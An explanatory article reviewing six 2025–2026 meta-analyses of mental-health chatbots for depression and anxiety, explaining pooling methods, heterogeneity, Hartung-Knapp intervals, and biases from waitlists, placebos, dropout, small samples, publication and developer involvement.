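In six meta-analyses published in 2025 and 2026, chatbots reduced depression symptoms more than control conditions did, by roughly 0.2 to 0.55 standard deviations on average. The effect on anxiety was usually smaller, and possibly zero. The reviews share many of the same trials, so they disagree mainly because the reviewers chose trials and calculated effects differently, and less because of new evidence.

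### How pooling works

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang et al., 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of chatbots that were at least partly generative. It combined depression, anxiety, stress and low mood into one outcome and found an average effect of 0.30.

That average is a weighted one. The simplest method assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and gives each a weight of 1 ÷ v, where v is the square of the standard error (the likely size of the chance error in the trial's result). Big trials have a small v and count for more. But the assumption makes little sense when one trial compares Therabot with a waitlist and another compares Limbic Care with a workbook. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ from trial to trial:

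weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

Here τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects. Software estimates it from how much more the results vary than they would by chance alone.

When results vary widely between trials, adding τ² gives small trials almost as much weight as large ones. An evenly split trial of 80 people has a v of about 0.05, and a trial the size of Limbic Care's, with 540 people, has a v of about 0.008. If τ² were zero, the larger trial would count more than six times as much. Zhang and colleagues put τ² at 0.33, which makes v + τ² about 0.38 for the smaller trial and 0.34 for the larger, so the larger trial counts only about 12% more. Their full model also allows for trials that measured several outcomes.

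Reviewers usually describe heterogeneity with I², the share of the variation between trial results that reflects real differences in effect rather than chance. I² is calculated from Q, which is the sum of each trial's squared distance from the average divided by that trial's sampling variance, v. If only chance were at work, Q would be about one less than the number of trials. Yuan, Dong and colleagues pooled ten trials in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. Their figures for depression imply a Q of about 28, compared with about 9 from chance alone, so I² is (28 − 9) ÷ 28, or 68%.

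Because I² is a proportion, a high value doesn't have to mean that the effects differ by much. In very large trials chance plays so small a part that even trivial differences can make up most of the variation. The prediction interval is more useful here, because it is in the same units as the effect:

confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier close to 2. More trials shrink SE and narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval stays wide because τ² measures real differences between settings, which further trials will not remove.

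In Zhang and colleagues' review, the average effect has a standard error of 0.14 and a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The interval only just excludes zero, so the average is probably positive. The prediction interval runs from −0.85 to 1.67, which means the true effect in a new trial of this kind could be a very large benefit, or could leave chatbot users much worse off than the control group. Zhang and colleagues describe the range as negligible to moderately large, which leaves out the negative end.

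Zhang and colleagues' interval is also centred on the wrong number. Its midpoint is 0.41, the average from a simpler model elsewhere in the paper, but it should be 0.30. An interval of the same width around 0.30 would run from about −0.96 to 1.56. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimated, chatbot users would do worse than the control group in about three settings out of ten.

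The number of participants looks wrong too. Zhang and colleagues report 6,314 for the 14 trials, but the sample sizes in their table add up to about 2,400, and they count only 5,469 people in all 26 studies they reviewed. The 6,314 figure may count the same people several times, once for each outcome or comparison.

The spread in results is less surprising given how different the pooled trials were. They included trials of Therabot and Limbic Care, but also trials in which ChatGPT gave patients information about anaesthesia before surgery or helped doctors explain a knee operation. Two others tested chatbots for practising spoken English, and one consisted of a 20-minute chat with Replika, a companion app. Chatbots meant mainly for company or emotional support had an average effect of about 0.8, while those meant for a task, such as giving information or leading exercises, averaged about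 zero. The pooled average of 0.30 therefore describes neither group well, though the trials differ too much to show that companionship is what helps.

### The six reviews

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covers the most trials, 39, and includes any chatbot and any kind of participant. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes only CBT chatbots and adults with at least mild symptoms. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues) calculates a separate average effect for each type.

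The newest review, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, covers 20 trials of generative chatbots. The review's figures cited here come from a physician's summary, *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026).

The table gives average effects with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour the chatbot.

| Review | Searched to | Trials | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety | Certainty or risk of bias |
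|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | March 2025 | 14 | Generative or partly generative | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) | 5 trials at high risk of bias, none at low risk |
| Du and colleagues | July 2025 | 15 | Scripted | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | Non-randomised studies allowed |
| | | | Generative | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | |
| Sohn and colleagues | October 2025 | 39 | 31 scripted, 8 generative | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) | 35 trials at high risk of bias |
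| Gong and colleagues | February 2026 | 29 | CBT, both types | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) | Low certainty |
| Yuan and colleagues | August 2026 | 10 | CBT, 8 scripted, 2 generative | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | Low certainty |
| Review summarised by Yesil | Published November 2026 | 20 | Generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) | Low to very low certainty; 14 trials at high risk of bias |

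If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.21 is a difference of about 1 point between the groups, and 0.55 is a little under 3 points. A certainty rating of low or very low means that the true average effect could differ substantially from the estimate.

Earlier reviews disagreed even more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 trials and found effects of 0.64 on depression and 0.70 on general distress. The intervals were wide, and the one for depression ran from 0.17 to 1.12. Sohn and colleagues cite another 2023 review that found an effect of 0.29 on depression and a 2024 review that found 0.82. Tieu and colleagues describe a further 2024 review, of 18 trials and 3,477 people, that found effects of 0.26 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety.

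The high figures from 2023 are still cited. In March 2026, *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* used the range of 0.6 to 0.7 as evidence that chatbots based on large language models work. But Li and colleagues ended their search in May 2023, and according to Sohn and colleagues, earlier meta-analyses included at most three generative chatbots. The 2023 average therefore mostly reflects the effect of older, non-generative chatbots.

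### Which trials count

Reviewers use the term "AI chatbot" loosely, and this affects which trials they pool. Yuan and colleagues call theirs the first meta-analysis of AI-based CBT chatbots, but eight of the ten programs chose from stored replies. Of the Chinese chatbots XiaoE and XiaoNan, Sohn and colleagues class the first as scripted and the second as generative, while Yuan and colleagues do the opposite. Because the generative group has only two to eight trials, moving one can noticeably change its average.

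The choice of participants also affects the average. Gong and colleagues excluded trials whose participants had no symptoms at the start, reasoning that these would hide the benefit. Sohn and colleagues included them, and the average effect on depression in their non-clinical group was only 0.07. Including such trials lowers the overall average whether or not chatbots help people who are depressed.

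Reviewers also pool very different control groups. Individual trials suggest that a chatbot should show a larger effect against a waitlist than against a book, but Yuan and colleagues found the reverse, with effects of 0.53 against books and 0.19 against waitlists. This probably reflects other differences between the trials rather than books being worse than nothing. Most of the book trials were small and recruited students or other young adults, while the waitlist group includes a large trial with health workers in Malawi. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review limited to university students, analysed the controls separately and found effects of about 0.4 against low-intensity controls but no reliable advantage over another conversational program.

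### How the calculation changes the answer

The Malawi trial also shows how much the weighting matters. Yuan and colleagues report an overall effect of 0.40 on depression, but averages of 0.25 for scripted chatbots and 0.27 for generative ones, and these two groups include all ten trials. An overall average can't be higher than both subgroup averages if the weights are the same, so the subgroup averages probably weight trials by precision alone, while the overall average uses random effects.

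The Malawi trial included 487 of the 1,301 participants and had an effect of only 0.07. When trials are weighted by precision alone, it gets more than a third of the total weight, and the average effect is about 0.25. A random-effects model reduces its weight to about 15%, which raises the average to 0.40. The 0.25 average is closer to the effect for a typical participant, while 0.40 is closer to the effect in a typical trial.

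Selective publication of small trials may also be inflating the averages. Reviews by Sohn and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs of this for depression, but Gong and colleagues did not. Such tests are unreliable when trials vary this much.

The highest recent estimate, the 0.55 from Gong and colleagues, partly reflects the unit of measurement. Sohn and colleagues compared the groups' scores at the end of the trial and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Gong and colleagues compared how far the scores had changed and divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which is smaller when people's scores before and after are closely related. If r is the correlation between the two scores and their spread stays the same:

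standard deviation of change = standard deviation of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

Many trials don't report the standard deviation of change, so Gong and colleagues estimated it for those trials, using an r of 0.85 for depression and 0.67 for anxiety. In the invented trial used earlier, the chatbot group ended 2 PHQ-9 points better off and scores had a standard deviation of 5, so the method of Sohn and colleagues gives an effect of 0.4. Gong and colleagues' method, with an r of 0.85, gives a standard deviation of change of about 2.7 and an effect of 0.73.

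If that correlation held in every trial, the 0.55 would be about 0.30 on the other scale, almost the same as the 0.31 that Sohn and colleagues found. The conversion is rough because some trials reported their own figures, but much of the apparent disagreement between the two largest reviews may come from the choice of divisor.

Gong and colleagues also reran the analysis without five outliers, the trials whose results lay furthest from the rest. The effect on depression rose from 0.55 to 0.65, I² fell from 78% to 46%, and the prediction interval narrowed from (−0.13, 1.23) to (0.21, 1.10). Removing outliers always makes the remaining results more consistent, and three of the five, including the Fido trial, had found no significant benefit. The change is therefore weaker evidence than Gong and colleagues suggest that the result is robust and that future trials can expect a more consistent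 benefit. Unless the excluded trials had some fault that the others lacked, the wider interval is the better guide to what future trials will find.

### The Hartung-Knapp adjustment

Whether an average counts as significant can depend on the statistical method, as the review of 20 generative trials shows. The usual confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It tends to be too narrow because it treats τ² as known exactly, although reviewers have to estimate it, often from a handful of trials.

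The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, also called Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman, recalculates the standard error from the observed spread of trial results around the average. It also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one that grows as the number of trials falls. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 trials and 2.26 for ten.

According to Yesil, the unadjusted effect on depression was 0.21, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.41. That implies a standard error of about 0.10. After the adjustment, the interval was −0.04 to 0.46, which implies a standard error of about 0.12 if all 20 trials measured depression:

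before: 0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or about 0.02 to 0.41

after: 0.21 ± 2.09 × 0.12, or about −0.04 to 0.46

The larger multiplier alone would have moved the lower end of the confidence interval almost exactly to zero, and the larger standard error moves it below zero. The P value rises from about 0.04 to 0.10, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

The best estimate is still 0.21, and both intervals cover much the same range, from little or no benefit to slightly less than half a standard deviation. Calling one result "significant" and the other "not significant" makes the two analyses seem to disagree far more than they do.

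The adjustment doesn't always change the conclusion. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to their ten trials, the confidence interval for depression widened only slightly, from 0.17–0.64 to 0.14–0.66. Their prediction interval ran from about −0.3 to 1.1 even before the adjustment, so the average benefit looks fairly secure, but the next trial could still find no benefit. The Zhang, Sohn and Gong reviews all used Hartung-Knapp or an equivalent in their main analyses, so their intervals in the table already allow for this uncertainty.

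### Why depression responds more consistently than anxiety

Every confidence interval for depression in the table lies above zero, except the one for the generative trials pooled by Du and colleagues. For anxiety, only the intervals from Sohn and colleagues and from Gong and colleagues do. The average effects on depression and anxiety can still be similar. Sohn and colleagues found 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, but the anxiety results varied more from trial to trial (I² of 94%, compared with 85%), so the anxiety average is less certain.

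Yuan and colleagues found no effect on anxiety in their review. The interval, −0.09 to 0.15, is narrow enough to rule out even a small average benefit of 0.2, and the eight trials that measured anxiety agreed closely with one another. These results don't support their suggestion that the review found no effect partly because only eight of its ten trials measured anxiety.

Their other suggestion, that the chatbots made little use of exposure, is more convincing. Treatment for anxiety often relies on this technique, in which a person gradually faces what they fear until the fear subsides. Only one of the ten chatbots used it, a program for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The others mostly taught skills such as restructuring thoughts and planning activities, which are better suited to depression. Exposure is also harder to automate, because a therapist adjusts the pace by watching how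 distressed the client is, while a chatbot usually has only the client's typed words. The idea remains untested, though, because the review included only one exposure trial.

Anxiety also covers a wider range of problems in these reviews. Zhang and colleagues combined general worry with nerves before surgery and fear of speaking English, and their prediction interval for anxiety was −1.08 to 2.05. One of the 2023 reviews that Sohn and colleagues cited separated the types and found an effect of 0.27 on generalised anxiety and 0.47 on specific anxieties.

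Part of the gap between the depression and anxiety effects may arise because Gong and colleagues assumed a higher correlation for depression, which inflates that effect more. If their assumed correlations held throughout, their effects of 0.55 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety would become about 0.30 and 0.21 on the scale of end scores.

### Have generative chatbots beaten scripted ones?

The newer reviews don't confirm the larger effects that Li and colleagues found for generative chatbots in 2023, although later papers have repeated that finding. Yuan and colleagues found practically identical effects on depression, 0.27 for generative and 0.25 for scripted chatbots. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference on either depression or anxiety. The eight generative trials in their review also showed no significant benefit on their own, which they think may be because there were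 so few.

Du and colleagues report higher average effects for generative chatbots than for scripted ones, especially on anxiety (0.71 compared with 0.15). But the intervals for the generative chatbots range from clear harm to enormous benefit, so the averages mean very little, and Du and colleagues conclude that robust evidence is lacking. Four of the five researchers work for a technology company in Beijing.

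In the review by Gong and colleagues, "rule-based" chatbots had slightly larger effects than "AI-based" ones on depression (0.59 versus 0.52) and anxiety (0.33 versus 0.16), but neither difference was significant. The "AI-based" group includes scripted programs such as Fido, so this comparison doesn't show whether generative chatbots work better than scripted ones.

All these comparisons are between groups of trials that differ in more than the software. A generative chatbot tested on depressed adults against a waitlist will probably look better than a scripted one tested on healthy students against a book, even if the two are equally effective. Only a trial that randomly assigns similar people to one type or the other can separate the effect of the software from the effects of these other differences.

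The closest these reviews come to comparing generative and scripted chatbots is a 2023 trial of Emohaa with 247 adults in China. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, one group got a scripted CBT chatbot, another got Emohaa, which combines scripted CBT exercises with a partly generative chatbot for emotional support, and a third was put on a waiting list. This design tests whether adding a generative chatbot to a scripted one helps, but not whether the generative chatbot could replace the scripted one. The trial is also a poor guide to today's chatbots because its language model had only 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is very small by current standards.

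According to Yesil, the November 2026 review found that generative chatbots held users' attention better and showed more empathy than scripted programs. They did not create a stronger therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond and shared sense of purpose between client and therapist, than the other conversational programs they were compared with. The Limbic Care trial also showed that greater use does not necessarily bring greater relief.

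## How much could study design be inflating the results?

Pooling trials averages out chance errors, but not errors that the trials share. If most trials overestimate their chatbots' benefits, the pooled effect on depression of 0.2 to 0.55 is also too high. Researchers have studied these errors for much longer in ordinary psychotherapy than in chatbots, so much of the evidence on their size comes from therapy trials.

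### Waitlists

People who sign up for a depression trial have decided to do something about their mood. If the researchers promise them a chatbot in eight weeks, they may put off seeing a doctor or making changes on their own. Their depression scores would then fall less than they would have without the promise, which makes the chatbot look more effective than it is.

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 333 therapy trials that used either a waitlist or usual care as the control. The average effect was 0.95 against waitlists and 0.63 against usual care. People who received therapy improved about equally in both kinds of trial, but control groups improved less on waitlists (a within-group change of 0.37) than in usual care (0.64). The gap in effects remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences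 between the trials, such as how they recruited people.

Usual care can include antidepressants or counselling, so part of that gap reflects the benefit of care rather than any harm from waiting. A fairer comparison is with people who neither receive nor expect treatment. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises a review by Mohr and colleagues that included such groups. Therapy had moderate effects compared with no treatment and larger effects compared with waitlists, as you would expect if people improve less when they are promised help later.

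In a trial of 185 problem drinkers in Toronto, Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge tested the effect of being told you are on a waiting list (*Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, 2013). Everyone received the same personalised feedback about their drinking. The researchers told half that this was the treatment, and the other half that they were on a waiting list and would get the treatment in four weeks.

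Four weeks later, 27.6% of the "treated" group were drinking within Canada's safe limits, compared with 13.6% of the "waiting" group. A few words in a letter may have caused this difference, but the researchers had not planned to use this measure, and the three they had planned showed no overall difference. Being in the "waiting" group seemed to matter mainly for people who had already started trying to cut down. Among them, the "waiting" group averaged 21 drinks a week and the "treated" group about 15. People who volunteer for a chatbot trial may well be in a similar frame of mind.

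Chatbot trials don't show the expected pattern of larger effects against passive controls. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between types of control. Gong and colleagues found a slightly larger effect on depression against active controls (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49), but they counted usual care as active, and the trials differed in many other ways. A meta-analysis of more than 100 trials of mental health apps, summarised by The Mental Elf, did find larger effects against inactive controls.

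If waitlists inflate chatbot results in the same proportion as therapy results, Therabot's effect of 0.85 on depression would be about 0.56 against usual care. This is a rough guess, because all the therapy trials included some human support. Cuijpers and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using waitlists in depression trials. A team that wants everyone to get the chatbot eventually can give the control group a workbook while it waits.

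### Expectation and placebo chatbots

In most chatbot trials, people know whether they have the chatbot, and they rate their own symptoms. A drug trial can hide who is getting the treatment by giving the control group a pill that looks like the real one. Hope can lift someone's mood for a while, which is a real improvement but not one that came from the therapy. It can also lead someone who feels no different to report milder symptoms, perhaps because they think the researchers would like that. Both make the chatbot's effect look larger.

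*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a placebo response from a placebo effect. The placebo response is any change that follows a sham treatment, including recovery that would have happened anyway. The placebo effect is the part of that change that comes from expectation and similar mechanisms.

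They argue that controlling for both in a trial of a language-model chatbot may require a sham that matches the chatbot in time, attention, appearance, notifications and back-and-forth conversation. A sham that is too dull will make the chatbot's benefit look too big, while one that accidentally contains some of the treatment can hide a real benefit.

The second problem is hard to avoid, because nobody is sure which part of a chatbot is the treatment. A sham chatbot that responds sympathetically might help people for the same reason as the real one. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT could count either as a rival treatment or as a placebo with everything except the therapeutic method.

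Researchers have tried or proposed several solutions:

- **Replace the exercises.** *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* describes a placebo version of an app that swapped the coaching for questionnaires and tests of attention and memory.
- **Change the subject.** *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on a trial by MIT and OpenAI, suggests using a chatbot that discusses only non-personal topics.
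- **Change one component.** In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone and colleagues compared a partly generative Woebot with its scripted version in a double-blind trial of 160 people. This can isolate what the generative part adds, but not whether Woebot works.

People in placebo groups can improve substantially. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials of digital programs, most of which used a placebo that replaced the active part with neutral content. PHQ-9 scores in the placebo groups improved by 0.44 on average (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59).

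That figure is a placebo response, meaning all the improvement in the placebo groups, because Hosono and colleagues did not subtract the change in an untreated group. The waitlist groups in Cuijpers and colleagues' review improved by 0.37, so most of the 0.44 might have happened without any app. The comparison is loose, though, because more than half of the digital trials recruited people who were not patients and so had less room to improve. Placebo groups improved more when participants had a diagnosed psychiatric disorder or higher starting scores. Either way, if a pilot reports a within-group change of 0.4 for its chatbot, people using a sham app could have improved as much.

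Such factors also account for much of the improvement in ordinary therapy. *Time-Dependent Changes* cites an estimate that nearly a third of the improvement in depression during supportive face-to-face therapy is natural recovery, and nearly half comes from non-specific factors, including attention and expectation. Improvement that comes from attention still benefits patients, but if that is how a chatbot works, something simpler might be enough.

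*Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control* (Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr, 2026) tested one simple alternative, the kind of TikToks, vlogs and infographics people find when they look for help online. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found this material about as credible as purpose-built programs, and that outcomes differed by less than 0.15.

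Druart and colleagues plan to classify the controls in every trial of a patient-facing language-model chatbot since January 2023 and judge whether each control was adequate. They published the plan in March 2026, before they began screening studies, and no results have appeared yet.

### Dropout

Some people stop using a chatbot but still fill in the final questionnaire, so an intention-to-treat analysis can include their scores. Others don't complete it, and if researchers leave them out of the analysis, the result depends on who dropped out.

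In a hypothetical trial, 100 people get a chatbot and 100 are in the control group. In the chatbot group, 25 people drop out, and they improve much less than those who stay. Everyone in the control group stays.

| | Fall in PHQ-9 among those who stayed | Fall among those who left | Fall for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5 points (75 people) | 1 point (25 people) | 4 points |
| Control | 3 points (100 people) | – | 3 points |
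| Chatbot's advantage | 2 points | – | 1 point |

With a standard deviation of 5, the true effect is 0.2, but an analysis of completers gives 0.4. The bias arises because dropout differed between the groups. Suppose a quarter of the control group had also left without improving, and the rest had improved by 4 points. The control group's average improvement would still be 3 points, and comparing completers would give the correct difference of 5 − 4 = 1 point. Dropout can also hide a benefit if people leave because they already feel better.

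Chatbot groups tend to lose more people than control groups. In *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) pooled 41 trials and found that about 22% of people assigned to a chatbot dropped out. In trials of up to eight weeks, their odds of dropping out were about 1.2 times those in the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. In longer trials, the odds were about 1.3 times as high. (The paper calls these figures log odds ratios, but they make sense only as ordinary odds ratios.) Dropout from the chatbot group was higher in trials with waitlists, so waitlists may bias results in two ways.

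The problem appears in a Hong Kong trial reported in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong et al., 2025). The trial assigned 285 adults to a set of scripted chatbots or a waitlist. By the one-month follow-up, 27% of the chatbot group had dropped out, compared with 9% of the waitlist group. The people who dropped out had started with an average PHQ-9 depression score of 9.6, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed.

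Among the people who answered, the chatbot group's average score was 0.95 points lower than at the start. In the statistical model, which uses everyone's available scores, it fell by 0.50 points. The waitlist group barely changed by either method. The chatbot group therefore improved more than the waitlist group by about 0.9 points in the raw averages and 0.6 in the model. The model can't correct for people who dropped out and got worse in ways their earlier scores didn't predict.

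Many researchers still analyse only the participants who complete the trial. Gong and colleagues found this in 16 of 29 trials. In an extreme example described in *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems*, Suganuma and colleagues excluded 55% of chatbot users because they had not completed at least 15 days.

The best remedy for dropout is to keep asking people for their final scores after they stop using the chatbot. If some scores are still missing, researchers can rerun the analysis assuming that those people did worse than the statistical model predicts, and report how much worse they would have to do for the benefit to disappear.

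### Small samples

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is looking for. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d at the usual 5% level, the approximate number in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the threshold for significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of passing it. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 393. (The formula gives 63 and 392, which are slightly too low.) Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. If 22% of participants drop out, a team has to recruit about 82 people per group to end up with 64 final scores in each.

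Small trials that reach significance exaggerate the effect, as the earlier example of pilots with 14 people per group showed. The same happens in somewhat larger trials when the true effect is small. If a chatbot's true effect is 0.2, a trial with 35 people per group, about the size of the first Woebot trial, reaches significance only if the measured effect is about 0.48 or more. Only about one in eight such trials would produce an effect that large.

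The average effect in those significant trials will be about 0.6, three times the true effect. With 393 people per group, an effect only has to reach 0.14 to be significant, and the average significant effect is about 0.22. A large, significant effect in a small trial is therefore a reason to repeat the trial with more people before trusting the size of the effect.

Research on language-model chatbots is still mostly at an early stage. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* reviewed 27 studies, of which 15 had fewer than 50 participants and 18 had no control group. Many of these were interview studies, for which small samples are normal, but only three of the 27 were randomised trials.

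### Unpublished trials and extra outcomes

The exaggeration in small trials carries over into the reviews if unsuccessful trials go unpublished. Researchers may not write up a disappointing result, or a journal may reject it. A company also has a financial reason not to publish results that make its product look bad.

The best way to measure how much publication bias inflates results is to start from a list of trials made before anyone knew the results. Driessen and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, did this with 55 trials of therapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 of which had never been published. According to *Raising Awareness for the Replication Crisis in Clinical Psychology*, adding the unpublished trials lowered the average effect from 0.52 to 0.39, a drop of a quarter.

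Nobody has a comparable list for chatbots, so reviewers look for gaps in the published results. They plot each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small trials with poor results suggests some are missing. *Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* found signs of such a gap among 14 trials of health chatbots and suggested that developers may be reluctant to share their results.

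A method called trim and fill goes further and adds imaginary trials to fill the gap. In Cuijpers and colleagues' review of therapy, it cut the average effect from 0.77 to 0.43. This correction is much bigger than the one Driessen and colleagues made with real unpublished results. It is also less reliable, because small trials can have larger effects for reasons other than missing trials, such as recruiting more severely ill people.

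Published papers can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 142 papers on psychotherapy for depression. Of these, 49 had been classed as negative in a meta-analysis, but only 12 abstracts concluded that therapy was no better than the control. Other researchers also cited positive trials nearly twice as often as negative ones.

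The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look positive by chance. If a chatbot does nothing and a trial has ten unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one reaches significance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure, but reporting only the best one still misleads readers. The unplanned result in the waitlist trial of drinkers deserves caution for the same reason.

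The remedy is for researchers to publicly register the trial, including its main outcome and planned analysis, before recruiting anyone. Registering late weakens this protection because researchers may already have seen some of the data. Limbic registered its trial five days after inviting people to take part, which is minor compared with registering after the results are in. Registration also leaves a public record of trials that are never published.

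### Developers who test their own chatbots

Developers can influence a trial without falsifying anything. They can pick a weak control, choose measures on which their chatbot is likely to do well, or decide not to publish. Good results can also have innocent explanations, since a developer knows how to get the software working properly and may pay for a trial only when early tests look promising.

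*Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions* found that developers took a direct part in 73% of 229 trials, which came from 29 reviews and covered many kinds of digital program. The teams that created Woebot, Limbic Care and Therabot all took part in testing their own chatbots.

In the same review, the odds of a significant result were 1.23 times as high in trials with developer involvement as in independent ones. The confidence interval, 1.16 to 1.31, is implausibly narrow for 229 trials. The researchers weighted trials by sample size, and the calculation probably counted each participant, rather than each trial, as an independent observation. If about half the trials had significant results, an ordinary comparison would give an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.2, which is compatible with no link. The review leaves for future research whether developers find larger effects.

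Developers were more likely to use one safeguard, with 2.47 times the odds of registering their trials in advance. The Limbic Care trial also shows that a company can publish a result it didn't want. Still, disclosures can be confusing. *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery* describes four studies of the app reSET-O that its maker or a partner company funded. All four had positive results. In two of them, the researchers said they had no relevant financial interests but also listed financial partnerships.

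An independent team should ideally repeat a developer's trial. If that isn't possible, outside statisticians can at least hold the data and run the analysis the developer registered.

### Models that disappear before the results are out

Trials take longer than software updates. Those by Limbic and by Kuta and colleagues both took more than a year from recruitment to publication.

Some people treat the effects in published trials as a minimum for what chatbots can do now, because newer models follow long conversations better and make fewer obvious mistakes. They reason that if an older model helped, its successor should help more.

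Even if newer models hold better conversations, they aren't necessarily better treatments. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of scripted and generative chatbots, which differ far more than two versions of ChatGPT do. Limbic Care held people's attention better than the workbook but didn't relieve their symptoms more. Newer models could still have an advantage, but these comparisons give no reason to assume one.

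A new model is also an untested treatment. It may agree with users more readily, handle a crisis differently or keep people talking for longer. Birk and colleagues note that a model that responds safely in a single exchange may still cause harm over a long conversation. Trials of outdated models could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well newer ones work, and nobody has measured this bias.

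A chatbot trial tests more than the model, because the developer's instructions, the safeguards and the app also affect what the user sees. Birk and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "we tested ChatGPT" is too vague to evaluate. Trial reports often omit this information. In *Improving the Usability of Randomized, Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence-based Chatbots*, Czere, Holgyesi and Pentek found that none of the trials they reviewed fully followed the reporting guideline for AI trials, and that trials often reported software versions poorly.

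Birk and colleagues edit or advise on research for *JMIR Mental Health*, a journal that publishes many chatbot studies. They write that studies of models no longer in use are generally of historical interest. They want researchers to look for the ingredients that make a chatbot helpful and test them in more than one model, so that the findings remain useful after a product is gone. For example, a trial could randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot with and without behavioural activation.

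### From flaws to ratings

Reviewers need a consistent way to judge all this. Many use a risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health research. The current version, RoB 2, has five parts:

- whether the randomisation was sound
- whether people got the treatment as intended
- whether outcome data are missing
- how the researchers measured the outcome
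- whether they selected which results to report

Reviewers rate each part as low risk, some concerns or high risk. A high-risk rating on any part makes the whole trial high risk.

Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of 39 chatbot trials as at high risk of bias, most often because participants who knew what treatment they were getting rated their own symptoms. Almost any chatbot trial without a convincing placebo can get this rating for that reason, even if the researchers did everything else well. The rating means that bias is likely, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is. RoB 2, the tool used for the ratings, also doesn't separately assess who paid for the trial or how weak the control was, so a trial that compares a chatbot with a waitlist can get the same rating as one that compares it with a workbook.

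The choice of risk-of-bias tool affects how chatbot trials compare with therapy trials. Cuijpers and colleagues rated 36% of their therapy trials as low risk, which looks much better than the chatbot record, but they used four criteria from an older version of the tool. None of the four covered whether participants knew which treatment they were getting.

Removing flawed trials usually shrinks the estimated effect of therapy. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* reports that the average effect fell from 0.63 to 0.31 after researchers excluded waitlist trials and those with some risk of bias, and adjusted for publication bias. If these corrections shrank chatbots' pooled effects by the same proportion, those effects would also fall by about half.

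Gong and colleagues found a larger effect on depression in chatbot trials with a low risk of bias (0.78) than in those with a high risk (0.59). This is some evidence against the idea that poor methods explain the whole benefit, but only four trials were low risk, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

GRADE, another widely used system, rates the certainty of a pooled result rather than the quality of each trial. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Reviewers can lower it to moderate, low or very low for any of five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias and indirectness. Indirectness means the people, treatments or outcomes in the trials differ from the ones the reader cares about.

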